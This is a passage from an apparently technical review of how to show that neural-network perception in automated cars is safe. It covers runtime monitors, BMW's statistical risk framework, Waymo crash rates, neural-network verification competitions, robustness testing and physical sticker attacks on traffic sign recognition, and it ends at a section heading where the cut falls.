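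Any monitor of this kind can catch only what its rules cover. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), monitors designed to prevent collisions detected none of the faults that made a car's assigned mission impossible, because they did not check for restricted areas or missed checkpoints. Rules about perception are especially hard to write. A rule might refer to the distance to a pedestrian, but a network's internal numbers do not correspond neatly to such quantities, a problem that *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) calls an open challenge. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) trains a model to work out these quantities from images, but an assessor then has to approve the ML component in the monitor as well as the one being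 monitored.

The FAME developers suggest pairing a network that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor at, for example, ASIL B. Under the decomposition rules, the network would then also have to meet ASIL B, so the team would still have to fit it into Part 6. The network could stay at QM only if the monitor met the whole ASIL D requirement alone, and a monitor that misses 2 failures in 31 does not meet that requirement.

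A monitor that caught 29 of every 31 dangerous failures would reduce their number about fifteenfold. If the whole function may fail dangerously only once in a billion hours, the figure for the strictest industrial levels, the network could then fail dangerously no more than once in about 65 million hours, or 7,400 years of continuous operation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows a more modest argument, that a monitor improves overall safety. Current monitors for pedestrian detection can support that argument, but a team still needs other evidence about the failures these monitors miss.

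## Judging the whole vehicle by its accident and error rates

The fourth view is that evidence of safety should be statistical. Adapting ISO 26262, writing an assurance argument and adding a monitor all concern how engineers build a car, but someone crossing the road cares more about how often such cars hit people. On this view, engineers should set a risk target for the whole vehicle and derive the requirements for its parts from that target.

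Engineers can count collisions without defining what a pedestrian is or interpreting a network's weights. A crash rate covers every cause, including software bugs, weak neural networks and parts that work separately but fail together. Engineers can compare it with the rate for human drivers, whose crashes police and insurers have recorded for decades. A target for the whole vehicle also gives engineers a basis for setting the pass marks that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open, because a detector is good enough if the car that uses it causes acceptably little harm.

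Analysing hazards one situation at a time also gets harder as the car takes over more of the driving. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues argue that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 does not directly suit automated driving, partly because the number of relevant situations may be very large.

### From an acceptable risk to an error rate

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW applied this view to its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away from the road but must take over when asked. BMW and its partners wrote the paper about their own method, and they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity rather than realism.

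The target is a "positive risk balance", meaning the car must injure people less often with the system on than human drivers would in the same conditions, with a margin for safety. In the paper's example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours in traffic jams. The comparison leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

Engineers then divide the permitted risk among hazard scenarios. For brief scenarios, they calculate the risk as a product:

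injury rate = λ × p(failure) × p(collision) × p(injury)

Here λ is how often the scenario occurs. The other terms are the probabilities that the system reacts wrongly, that a wrong reaction leads to a collision, and that the collision causes an injury of the given severity.

Suppose that once in 50 hours of driving, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. Suppose also that a car that does not react always hits the stopped vehicle, and that one in ten of these collisions is fatal. A system that never reacted would cause 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours. If engineers allow one death from this scenario per billion hours of driving, the system can fail to react in at most 5 of every 10 million encounters.

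Some scenarios need no such requirement. The engineers in the example accept the risk of a tree falling just in front of the car because this rarely happens. If a function such as automatic lane changing would need an unrealistically low failure rate, they remove it from the product.

### Testing the parts to estimate the whole

Engineers would need about 2 million successful encounters to show a failure rate of 5 in 10 million directly, far too many to stage on a test track. Werling and colleagues propose three separate channels, using a camera, a radar and a lidar. The car brakes if at least two detect the obstacle, so it still responds correctly when only one channel misses an obstacle or raises a false alarm.

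In their example, engineers record 1,000 encounters, in which the three sensors miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. The engineers estimate each miss probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), so that a sensor with no recorded misses does not count as perfect. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

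This is about 1 in 91,000. Engineers who tested only the complete system would need roughly 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so knowing the design reduces the testing a hundredfold.

But the result is still about 22 times the rate allowed for the stopped vehicle, and it depends heavily on the sensors' misses being independent. If the misses of the second and third sensors had a correlation of just 0.1, the vote would fail at least once in 4,000 encounters. A test of 1,000 encounters would probably contain no joint miss, so the engineers might never notice the correlation.

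In the full method, Werling and colleagues account for problems that are not independent. They note that radar and lidar can both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background, and that rain shortens detection distances and also makes the road slippery. They represent such shared causes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, with probabilities attached. A computer then draws random conditions from the network and calculates the outcome of each encounter.

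Engineers vary conditions on a test track to find out which ones matter. In an example with made-up data, 100 runs that change one condition at a time fail to show that the angle of the stopped vehicle affects detection. A set of 96 runs covering every combination does show it, because the angle's effect depends partly on the car's speed.

For the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of 1.12 severe or fatal injuries per million hours. This scenario alone exceeded the total rate for human drivers in the example by more than seven times. Most of the risk came from high speeds, at which all three sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed more room to stop. More precise braking would have helped little. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, and adjusted the limit until the risk was within the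 budget.

### What the framework adds to the standards

BMW's method uses the existing standards, but Werling and colleagues consider them incomplete for cars whose drivers may look away. Under ISO 26262, they say, engineers should resolve every error they find, which is impossible for perception. ISO 21448 recommends dividing a risk target for the vehicle into performance requirements for its parts but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 starts after this step, with error rates already assigned to the AI component.

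This last criticism is fair. In Hawkins's stop sign example, the team starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles without deriving it from a risk of injury. BMW's framework adds this missing step, and BMW's engineers still use ISO/PAS 8800 to develop the networks.

However, the framework does not put a probability on everything. Werling and colleagues rely on ISO 26262 to deal with software bugs because they know of no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. Their total also covers only the scenarios engineers have thought of, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that is sure to find every scenario. An average can also hide an uneven distribution of harm. A car that protected its passengers very well might have a positive risk balance even if it hit more pedestrians than human drivers do.

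The framework also does not fit well with ASILs. None of the three sensor channels can meet the safety requirement alone, so engineers cannot use ASIL decomposition, and each channel in the example keeps the original ASIL B. Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard should tie each ASIL to a failure probability, as IEC 61508 does for its own levels.

### How far a fleet must drive

Engineers could avoid much of this modelling by driving the finished car and counting crashes. How far they must drive depends on how rare the crashes are. If events occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a record this good would have only a 5 percent chance:

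e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Test driving is a manageable way to check the rate of common failures. Werling and colleagues mention a lane-keeping system that, with an attentive driver, is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours. Showing that it meets this limit takes 3,000 hours of driving without a failure, which a few test cars can complete in several months.

Deaths are much rarer than crashes. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence, cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

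Even a fleet with half the human death rate could easily fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of none. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has now driven almost that far. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo announced the results on 24 September, and Waymo publishes these crash rates per million miles:

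| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The reduction in serious injuries is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 at the human rate. The improvement was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these may include many in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind.

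The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82 percent.

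The comparison with human drivers is still imperfect. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, as well as many older cars with fewer safety features. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles that tested the effect of newer cars. Waymo's fleet had 92 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 percent fewer than recent models. The count of serious injuries might also be slightly low, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

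Waymo produces these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data and uses methods from peer-reviewed work by its researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied those methods to the first 56.7 million miles.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, then kept only the crashes they judged a person would normally have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human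 drivers.

IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results for all police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix and 35 percent fewer in San Francisco to 4 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies reported crashes but not driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates, and the good results therefore apply only to Waymo.

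Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. It said that its data to December 2025 covered too few miles for a statistically significant result. The total of 271.3 million miles is close to 275 million, but 275 million is enough only if nobody dies. The national death rate is also not directly comparable, because it includes motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

### When the software changes

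The 3/n rule also assumes that the same system drove all the miles, but Waymo's record combines many software and hardware versions. If engineers retrain a network, a strict assessor would reset *n* to zero.

Waymo combines the miles driven by different versions because separating them would make the results less certain. It notes that researchers do the same when they study emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. Combining versions is a reasonable way to find out whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it gives weaker evidence about a newly installed version, since millions of safe miles from older versions would hide a new fault.

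A fleet needs longer to gather evidence about rarer types of crash. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 500,000 miles a day in the four cities it had already reported on. Suppose every car received a new software version at once. In a week, the fleet would have about 2 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and 13 at the human rate, so Waymo would soon notice if the new version were no better than human drivers. Showing a lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers would take about four weeks without one. For fatal crashes, it would take 18 months without one. A company that updates its software more often than every 18 months can never complete the fatal-crash test for a single version.

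Component tests are faster to repeat. BMW's engineers record the raw sensor data from their track tests, so they can run each new version of the software on the same encounters. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data, because software that developers keep adjusting to the same recordings may do better on them than on the road.

### ISO's draft on counting crashes

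ISO has started to standardise parts of this approach. Its 2025 specification for automated driving, ISO/TS 5083, includes optional worked examples of a numerical risk target and of validation by collision rates, both for use before launch. BSI notes that the specification exempts systems already in use or development when it was published.

ISO's TS 25536, *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, will recommend good practice for post-launch studies like those by Waymo and IIHS. DIN's register entry for it, *Road vehicles*, lists the project's start date as 28 January 2026. ISO moved it to the working-draft stage on 18 June.

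The draft is probably based on the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for such studies by Waymo researchers and others, which Waymo says is becoming an international standard. The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile because miles per crash can mislead. For example, adding 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 50 percent when the starting point is 250,000, but by only 25 percent when it is 750,000.

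A common method would also help prevent mismatched comparisons. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each crash of its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 instead would make the company look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

TS 25536 will cover only crashes. ISO has excluded near misses, simulation and any assessment before launch, which other documents address. The stated scope also includes no limit on the acceptable crash rate, so an authority could use the finished document to check a company's calculations but would still have to set the limit itself.

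### Evidence before the first crash

The main objection to crash statistics is that they arrive too late. If a new driving system is worse than human drivers, people have to be hurt before the numbers show it. Engineers also can't tell from crash rates what to fix. A rise in pedestrian injuries could come from the detector, from the software that predicts where people will walk, or from worn brakes.

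Defenders of the statistical view reply that simulation can supply some evidence in advance. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids typical human errors, but it provides little evidence about errors that only a machine would make, because no such error caused the original crashes.

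Simulation can also help find the part at fault. In BMW's example, engineers traced the risk in the blocked lane to the car's speed before releasing the system to customers. They could do this only because they had modelled the sensors, the vote and the brakes separately. The fourth view therefore still needs evidence about components, and combining that evidence is also difficult.

Companies can also release a system in stages to limit how many people it could hurt if it is unsafe. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to start in four new cities with only employees as passengers, and was testing a new car model with a specialist on board. BMW began with slow motorway traffic, where there are few pedestrians and crashes are less severe. Werling and colleagues describe a team that could work around the clock to examine every emergency stop in the customer fleet and switch the system off on a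 stretch of road where problems cluster.

A staged release can reveal common failures but not rare ones. After 1 million miles without an injury crash, a company can be 95 percent confident that its injury crash rate is below 3 per million miles, which is slightly better than Waymo's human benchmark. From the same miles, it can be equally confident only that its death rate is below 275 times the national rate.

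Waymo uses acceptance criteria and a safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash data later to check that process. BMW also had to estimate the risk before it had any customers. Such an estimate is only as accurate as the error rates it uses, and engineers measure most of those on test tracks and recorded data, where conditions may differ from those the car will meet.

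## Whether measured robustness shows safety on the road

Engineers can prepare for conditions that the recordings lack by deliberately disturbing the recorded data and checking whether the detector still works. Those who want to adapt ISO 26262 think such robustness tests belong naturally in its tables, next to fault injection and boundary tests. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues in a French research project on approving automated vehicles, also includes robustness among the properties that tests and audits of such vehicles should cover.

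Critics reply that researchers choose disturbances that are easy to compute rather than those that cause crashes. Both sides may be right about different tests, because claims of "robustness" can rest on anything from a mathematical proof about tiny pixel changes to a drive through real fog.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

The strictest version is local robustness. Let f be a network that assigns a class to an image, x₀ a test image and ε (epsilon) a small distance. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

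f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

The distance here is the largest change to any single value in the image. Cameras usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets every value move by up to two steps, which a person would hardly notice. Even a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels then has up to about 10^2147 possible versions, which is too many to test one by one, though a proof can cover them all.

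The definition does not require f(x₀) to be correct. If the detector misses the man in the dark coat, a proof of local robustness shows that it also misses him in every slightly altered version of the image.

The simplest robustness proofs use interval arithmetic. Suppose a tiny network computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and the car brakes if the score is positive. The input x₁ can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and the highest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. Every possible score is positive, so the car brakes for all inputs in these ranges.

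With more layers, the intervals become too wide. Suppose one layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ over the same box, and the next computes a − b. Then a lies in [1.3, 1.7] and b in [0.3, 0.7], so interval arithmetic puts a − b in [0.6, 1.4]. But a − b equals 2x₂, which never falls below 0.8. If braking required a − b to be above 0.65, the car would brake for every input in the box, but interval arithmetic could not prove this because its lower bound is 0.6.

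A solver can then split the range of x₁ at 1.0 and repeat the calculation on each half. Each half gives [0.7, 1.3], which is enough for a proof. This method, called branch and bound, computes bounds and, wherever they are too loose, splits the case and computes them again.

For large networks, solvers often split on neurons instead of inputs. The ReLU, a common type of neuron, passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero. If the bounds show the value always has the same sign, the neuron needs no split. Otherwise the solver has to consider both cases, so *n* such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. Good solvers rule out most combinations in large groups. They also replace plain intervals with linear formulas that record how each neuron depends on the inputs, which would have solved the example above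 without a split.

Such a method is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The time is the difficulty.

### What solvers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare their solvers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

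Tools for solving problems about small networks have improved considerably. One set of 186 problems concerns networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Some of these problems originally took days or never finished, but three tools now solve all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Because the five inputs are measured quantities, engineers can also write rules for whole regions of flight, whereas nobody can write such a rule for "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

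The winner's results on the benchmarks closest to driving were mixed:

| Benchmark | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO detector | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

The sign classifiers are compact networks for cheap processors. The best of them recognises 96 percent of ordinary German signs, but high accuracy on ordinary signs gave these networks little protection against altered images. There were nine problems for each maximum change of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in steps of brightness. Only 27 problems allowed changes larger than 3, so at least nine of the 36 counterexamples must have involved changes of 3 or less.

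The YOLO result looks much better, but it is for images of 52 by 52 pixels, and a 2.3-megapixel car camera records about 850 times as many pixels. The property is also weak, since it holds as long as at least one box still identifies the same object. A proof does not rule out a false box elsewhere in the image, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

In the cruise control benchmark, the winning tool reported 34 proofs and two other tools reported 17 counterexamples. That makes 51 answers to 50 problems, so at least one problem earned points both as proved and as refuted, probably because of rounding. Ladner and colleagues gave full points to counterexamples that hold only within a tolerance of 0.0001, and they note that such borderline cases can change with how a computer runs the network. A car's processor may round differently again, so a team has to show that its proof also applies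 to the network as it runs in the car.

Larger networks generally take longer to check. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, the solver had 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 6.6 percent of the images with a standard network and on 14.3 percent with a wider one. Size is not the only factor. The winner also solved all 18 problems on a network with 138 million weights, but some of these problems allowed a change to only a single pixel.

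Training a network so that solvers can verify it also lowers its accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness at ε = 2/255 classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and the solver could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. At 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2 and 35.5 percent. A pedestrian detector with a similar loss of accuracy would miss many more people in undisturbed images.

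Solvers can be wrong. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. The organisers want solvers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would help carmakers, because ISO 26262 requires them to justify their confidence in the tools they use.

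Ullrich and colleagues wrote in 2024 that formal proofs of safety could not yet be expected for complex AI systems in cars. The 2026 results make such proofs realistic for small networks with few inputs, but still not for complex systems.

### Guarantees from random noise

In randomised smoothing, an engineer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every value in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. The method needs no solver, only the network's outputs, so it works for a network of any size.

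The guarantee comes from overlap. If somebody alters the original image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too, and most of it still covers the same images as before. The vote can therefore change only a little. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the top class with probability *p*, the smoothed answer cannot change within the radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A share *p* of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the radius R is about 0.58. Raising *p* to 0.999 increases R only to 0.77, and R is zero at *p* = 0.5.

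This radius limits the total change to the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If they all change equally, a radius of 0.58 allows each to change by about 0.0015, less than half a step of brightness. A raindrop that covers 100 pixels and changes each of their 300 values by 0.5 produces a distance of 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7, which is about 15 times the radius.

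Engineers also have to estimate *p*. Showing with 95 percent confidence that *p* is at least 0.99 takes about 300 noisy copies of an image, all given the same answer. A car processing ten images a second this way would have to run its network 3,000 times a second. The team could run the calculation in the laboratory instead, but the guarantee would then apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the single run of the network in the car.

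### Training and testing on disturbed images

Adversarial training tries to make a network more robust in the first place. Ordinary training looks for weights *w* that give a low error score L on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low score on the worst version of each image:

minimise over w the average of max L(w, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *y* is the correct label and δ is the disturbance. To find a harmful δ, the program works out which way to shift each pixel to raise the error, takes a small step in that direction, and trims any change that exceeds ε. After several steps, it trains the network on the result. With ten steps per image, training takes roughly ten times as long. The network then resists the disturbances that the program found, but adversarial training alone does not prove that it is robust, because a better search may still find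 others that cause errors.

Testing for weather needs a different kind of disturbance, because fog changes a whole scene in a way that no small ε describes. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) collects 72 disturbances from earlier work, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar. The camera disturbances include noise, blur, snow, glare, raindrops, wrong colours and distorted shapes, each at five levels of severity.

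Lambertenghi and colleagues disturb lidar data to imitate weather, using a simplified method because full physical models ran too slowly for a moving car. In fog, a laser pulse is less likely to return from a distant object, so the program keeps a point at distance *d* with probability e^(−αd) and deletes it otherwise. If α is 0.02 per metre, it keeps about 82 percent of the points at 10 metres and 37 percent at 50. It also adds false points close to the sensor, where droplets would reflect the beam.

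Synthetic weather resembles real weather to varying degrees. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how well models label each part of a street scene under artificial disturbances and in real bad weather. Across models, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.76 overall and 0.87 for snow. The correlation for night was only 0.27, because darkening a daytime photograph does not add headlights, reflections or street lamps. A team could reasonably use artificial snow to choose between two detectors, but it needs real night images to compare them in the dark.

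Tests in real weather show large losses in performance. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on about 12,400 images from clear days and tested them in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. Performance fell by up to 62.9 percent at night. It fell most for buses and least for cars, but the night images contained only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the results for those two classes are rough. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different collections, so some of the loss may be due to different cameras and streets.

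Mahin and colleagues summarise each detector with an index, its average score in bad weather divided by its score in clear weather. DETR, a transformer-based detector, had the lowest index, 0.69. The index is a poor pass criterion because it can rank a weak detector above a better one. A detector that scores 0.40 in clear weather and 0.36 in bad weather gets 0.90, which counts as highly robust. One that scores 0.80 and 0.56 gets 0.70, which counts as moderately weak, although it performs better in both conditions.

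Sensor faults can also combine. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested six detectors that use both camera and lidar. A failed camera or a weak lidar echo alone had little effect, but the two together seriously degraded detection. If a table required testing only one fault at a time, the tests would miss this combined effect. The detector with the best scores on clean data was also not the most robust.

Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a steering network further on disturbed images, which made it more robust to rain, glare and sensor artefacts without making it worse in normal conditions.

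### Stickers on traffic signs

Some disturbances are deliberate. Since 2017, researchers have designed stickers and posters that make a neural network miss a traffic sign or detect one that isn't there. They mostly tested these on academic models, which left open whether the same attacks would work on commercial cars.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. The attacks were designed to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against public sign-recognition models and checked whether they also worked on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, three times each.

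The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two, both against stop sign recognition in the same car model, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers.

Part of the explanation may lie outside the neural network. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for as little as one second, and still had it stored a minute after the researchers removed it. They cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If there are ten such moments, and the sticker has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only about 35 percent of approaches.

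The same memory makes false signs more dangerous. A fake sign with only a 10 percent chance of fooling the network at each moment would fool it at least once on 65 percent of approaches. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to include the memory, some hiding attacks reported to succeed 50 to 90 percent of the time succeeded at most 6.6 percent of the time. A single robustness score for the network would not show this difference between the two kinds of attack.

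These results are reassuring about the published attacks, but less so about future ones. The researchers drove at 5 mph in an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, and one car model still failed completely. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) also found that earlier attacks had limited effect when the test included tracking, planning and control, but it then introduced a new attack designed for the whole driving system. A safety case therefore cannot assume that a design is permanently protected because it happened to defeat old attacks.

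### Whether the scores predict failures

The sign study compares a network's score with what the whole car does. The same comparison is the best way to settle the dispute about robustness tests. For ordinary disturbances, the most direct evidence comes from Lambertenghi and colleagues, who added their disturbances to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove itself along a 450-metre street. The street was in a 30 km/h zone and had curves and parked vehicles but no lane markings.

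Scores from recorded data did not show which disturbances were most harmful. Some camera disturbances that looked mild on recordings led to lane departures or collisions, while others that greatly changed the network's output had little visible effect on the driving. The lidar disturbances reduced detection more consistently, but this reduction also predicted failures on the road only weakly.

Measured robustness may not show safety on the road, partly because an average error does not show how large individual errors are or whether they occur together. If a steering network is wrong by 1 degree in each of 100 images, its average error is 1 degree and the car may drift slightly. If it is wrong by 8 degrees in ten consecutive images and correct in the rest, its average error is only 0.8 degrees, but the car may hit a parked van. Tests on recordings also leave out feedback, because the next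 image is the same whatever the network does. On the road, a steering error moves the car, and the next image may show a view that the network has rarely seen.

The study provides limited evidence about a pedestrian detector. Its camera system was a small network that produced only steering commands, and its lidar system found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a trained detector. The street also had no crossings.

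Studies of driving networks in simulators reach a similar conclusion. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that the usual error measure on recorded data was only very weakly related to how well a network drove. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covered more simulated towns and found an even weaker link. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato, 2022) reports correlations of −0.55 or lower between standard scores and a measure of how far the car strays. Sato takes this to mean that some improvements in the standard scores may have made driving worse.

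The main evidence on the other side comes from object detectors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car and found that their scores on recorded data agreed well with driving quality. The best-known combined score had a correlation of 0.85, so it accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in driving quality between detectors. This makes sense because a detector passes a list of objects to planning software that can compensate for brief errors, whereas a steering network acts on the car directly. However, the study compared the general accuracy of different detectors over 36 routes and did not test whether a robustness score predicts which disturbance will make a given detector cause a crash.

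A model can score well on robustness because it ignores its cameras. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) cites driving models that performed almost as well on recorded data when researchers blanked the camera images. Such models can rely on the car's own speed and direction, which are often enough to predict the next few seconds of an ordinary drive. A model that does this would pass any fog test on those recordings but could still drive into a pedestrian.

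Simulators avoid that mistake because the car's actions affect what happens next, but their scores can also be misleading. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined the comfort score in Bench2Drive, the leading simulator benchmark for end-to-end driving. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still.

Newer tests come closer to measuring safety on the road. Bench2Drive-Robust adds camera failures, errors in the car's estimate of its own motion, and control delays to simulated drives. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) compares a planned path with the recorded movement of a hazard, with and without camera degradation. This kind of test can distinguish whether mud on the camera hides a hazard, such as a child, or only covers the sky.

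On this evidence, the critics are right that a robustness score from recorded data does not predict which conditions will cause a crash. The tests are still useful, because a detector that fails badly in recorded fog has a weakness the team must deal with, whatever its average score.

### What a robustness result can support

A proof of local robustness can support a narrow claim, for example that sensor noise of up to two brightness steps does not change the detector's output on the verification images. This is useful where engineers know the size of the disturbance from the camera's data sheet. The proof does not cover rain or other images, though proofs on many images can support a statistical estimate for similar ones. If a solver proves robustness for 66 percent of 10,000 test images, the team can estimate that the share among similar images is between 65 and 67 percent.

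Corruption tests can support limits on where the car may drive, such as a minimum visibility, if the team has checked the test's severity levels against real fog. The team must also weight the results by how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector normally misses 0.5 percent of pedestrians but misses 5 percent in fog. If 1 percent of its encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, the overall miss rate rises only to 0.545 percent. If darkness doubles the miss rate but accounts for a quarter of the encounters, the overall rate rises to 0.625 percent. Night would then deserve more of the team's effort, even though fog has the worse robustness score. A low average would still not justify driving in fog, where the detector is ten times as likely as usual to miss a pedestrian.

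ISO could reasonably require robustness testing for perception networks, since it finds real weaknesses with little effort. A pass mark such as "loses no more than 10 percent in fog" would be harder to justify, because the acceptable loss depends on the rest of the car. The requirement would be more useful if teams also had to repeat a sample of the tests in a complete vehicle, including some disturbances that looked harmless on recordings. The list of disturbances would still be incomplete, so the car would need some way to recognise untested conditions.

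## Whether a network's own uncertainty can be relied on while driving

Uncertainty estimates are meant to warn a car of untested conditions so that it can slow down before the detector misses anyone. Sceptics object that the estimates come from the same kind of model they distrust, trained on the same images. If those images include nobody in a carnival costume, a detector may fail to recognise such a person and still report high confidence.

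### Noisy data and missing knowledge

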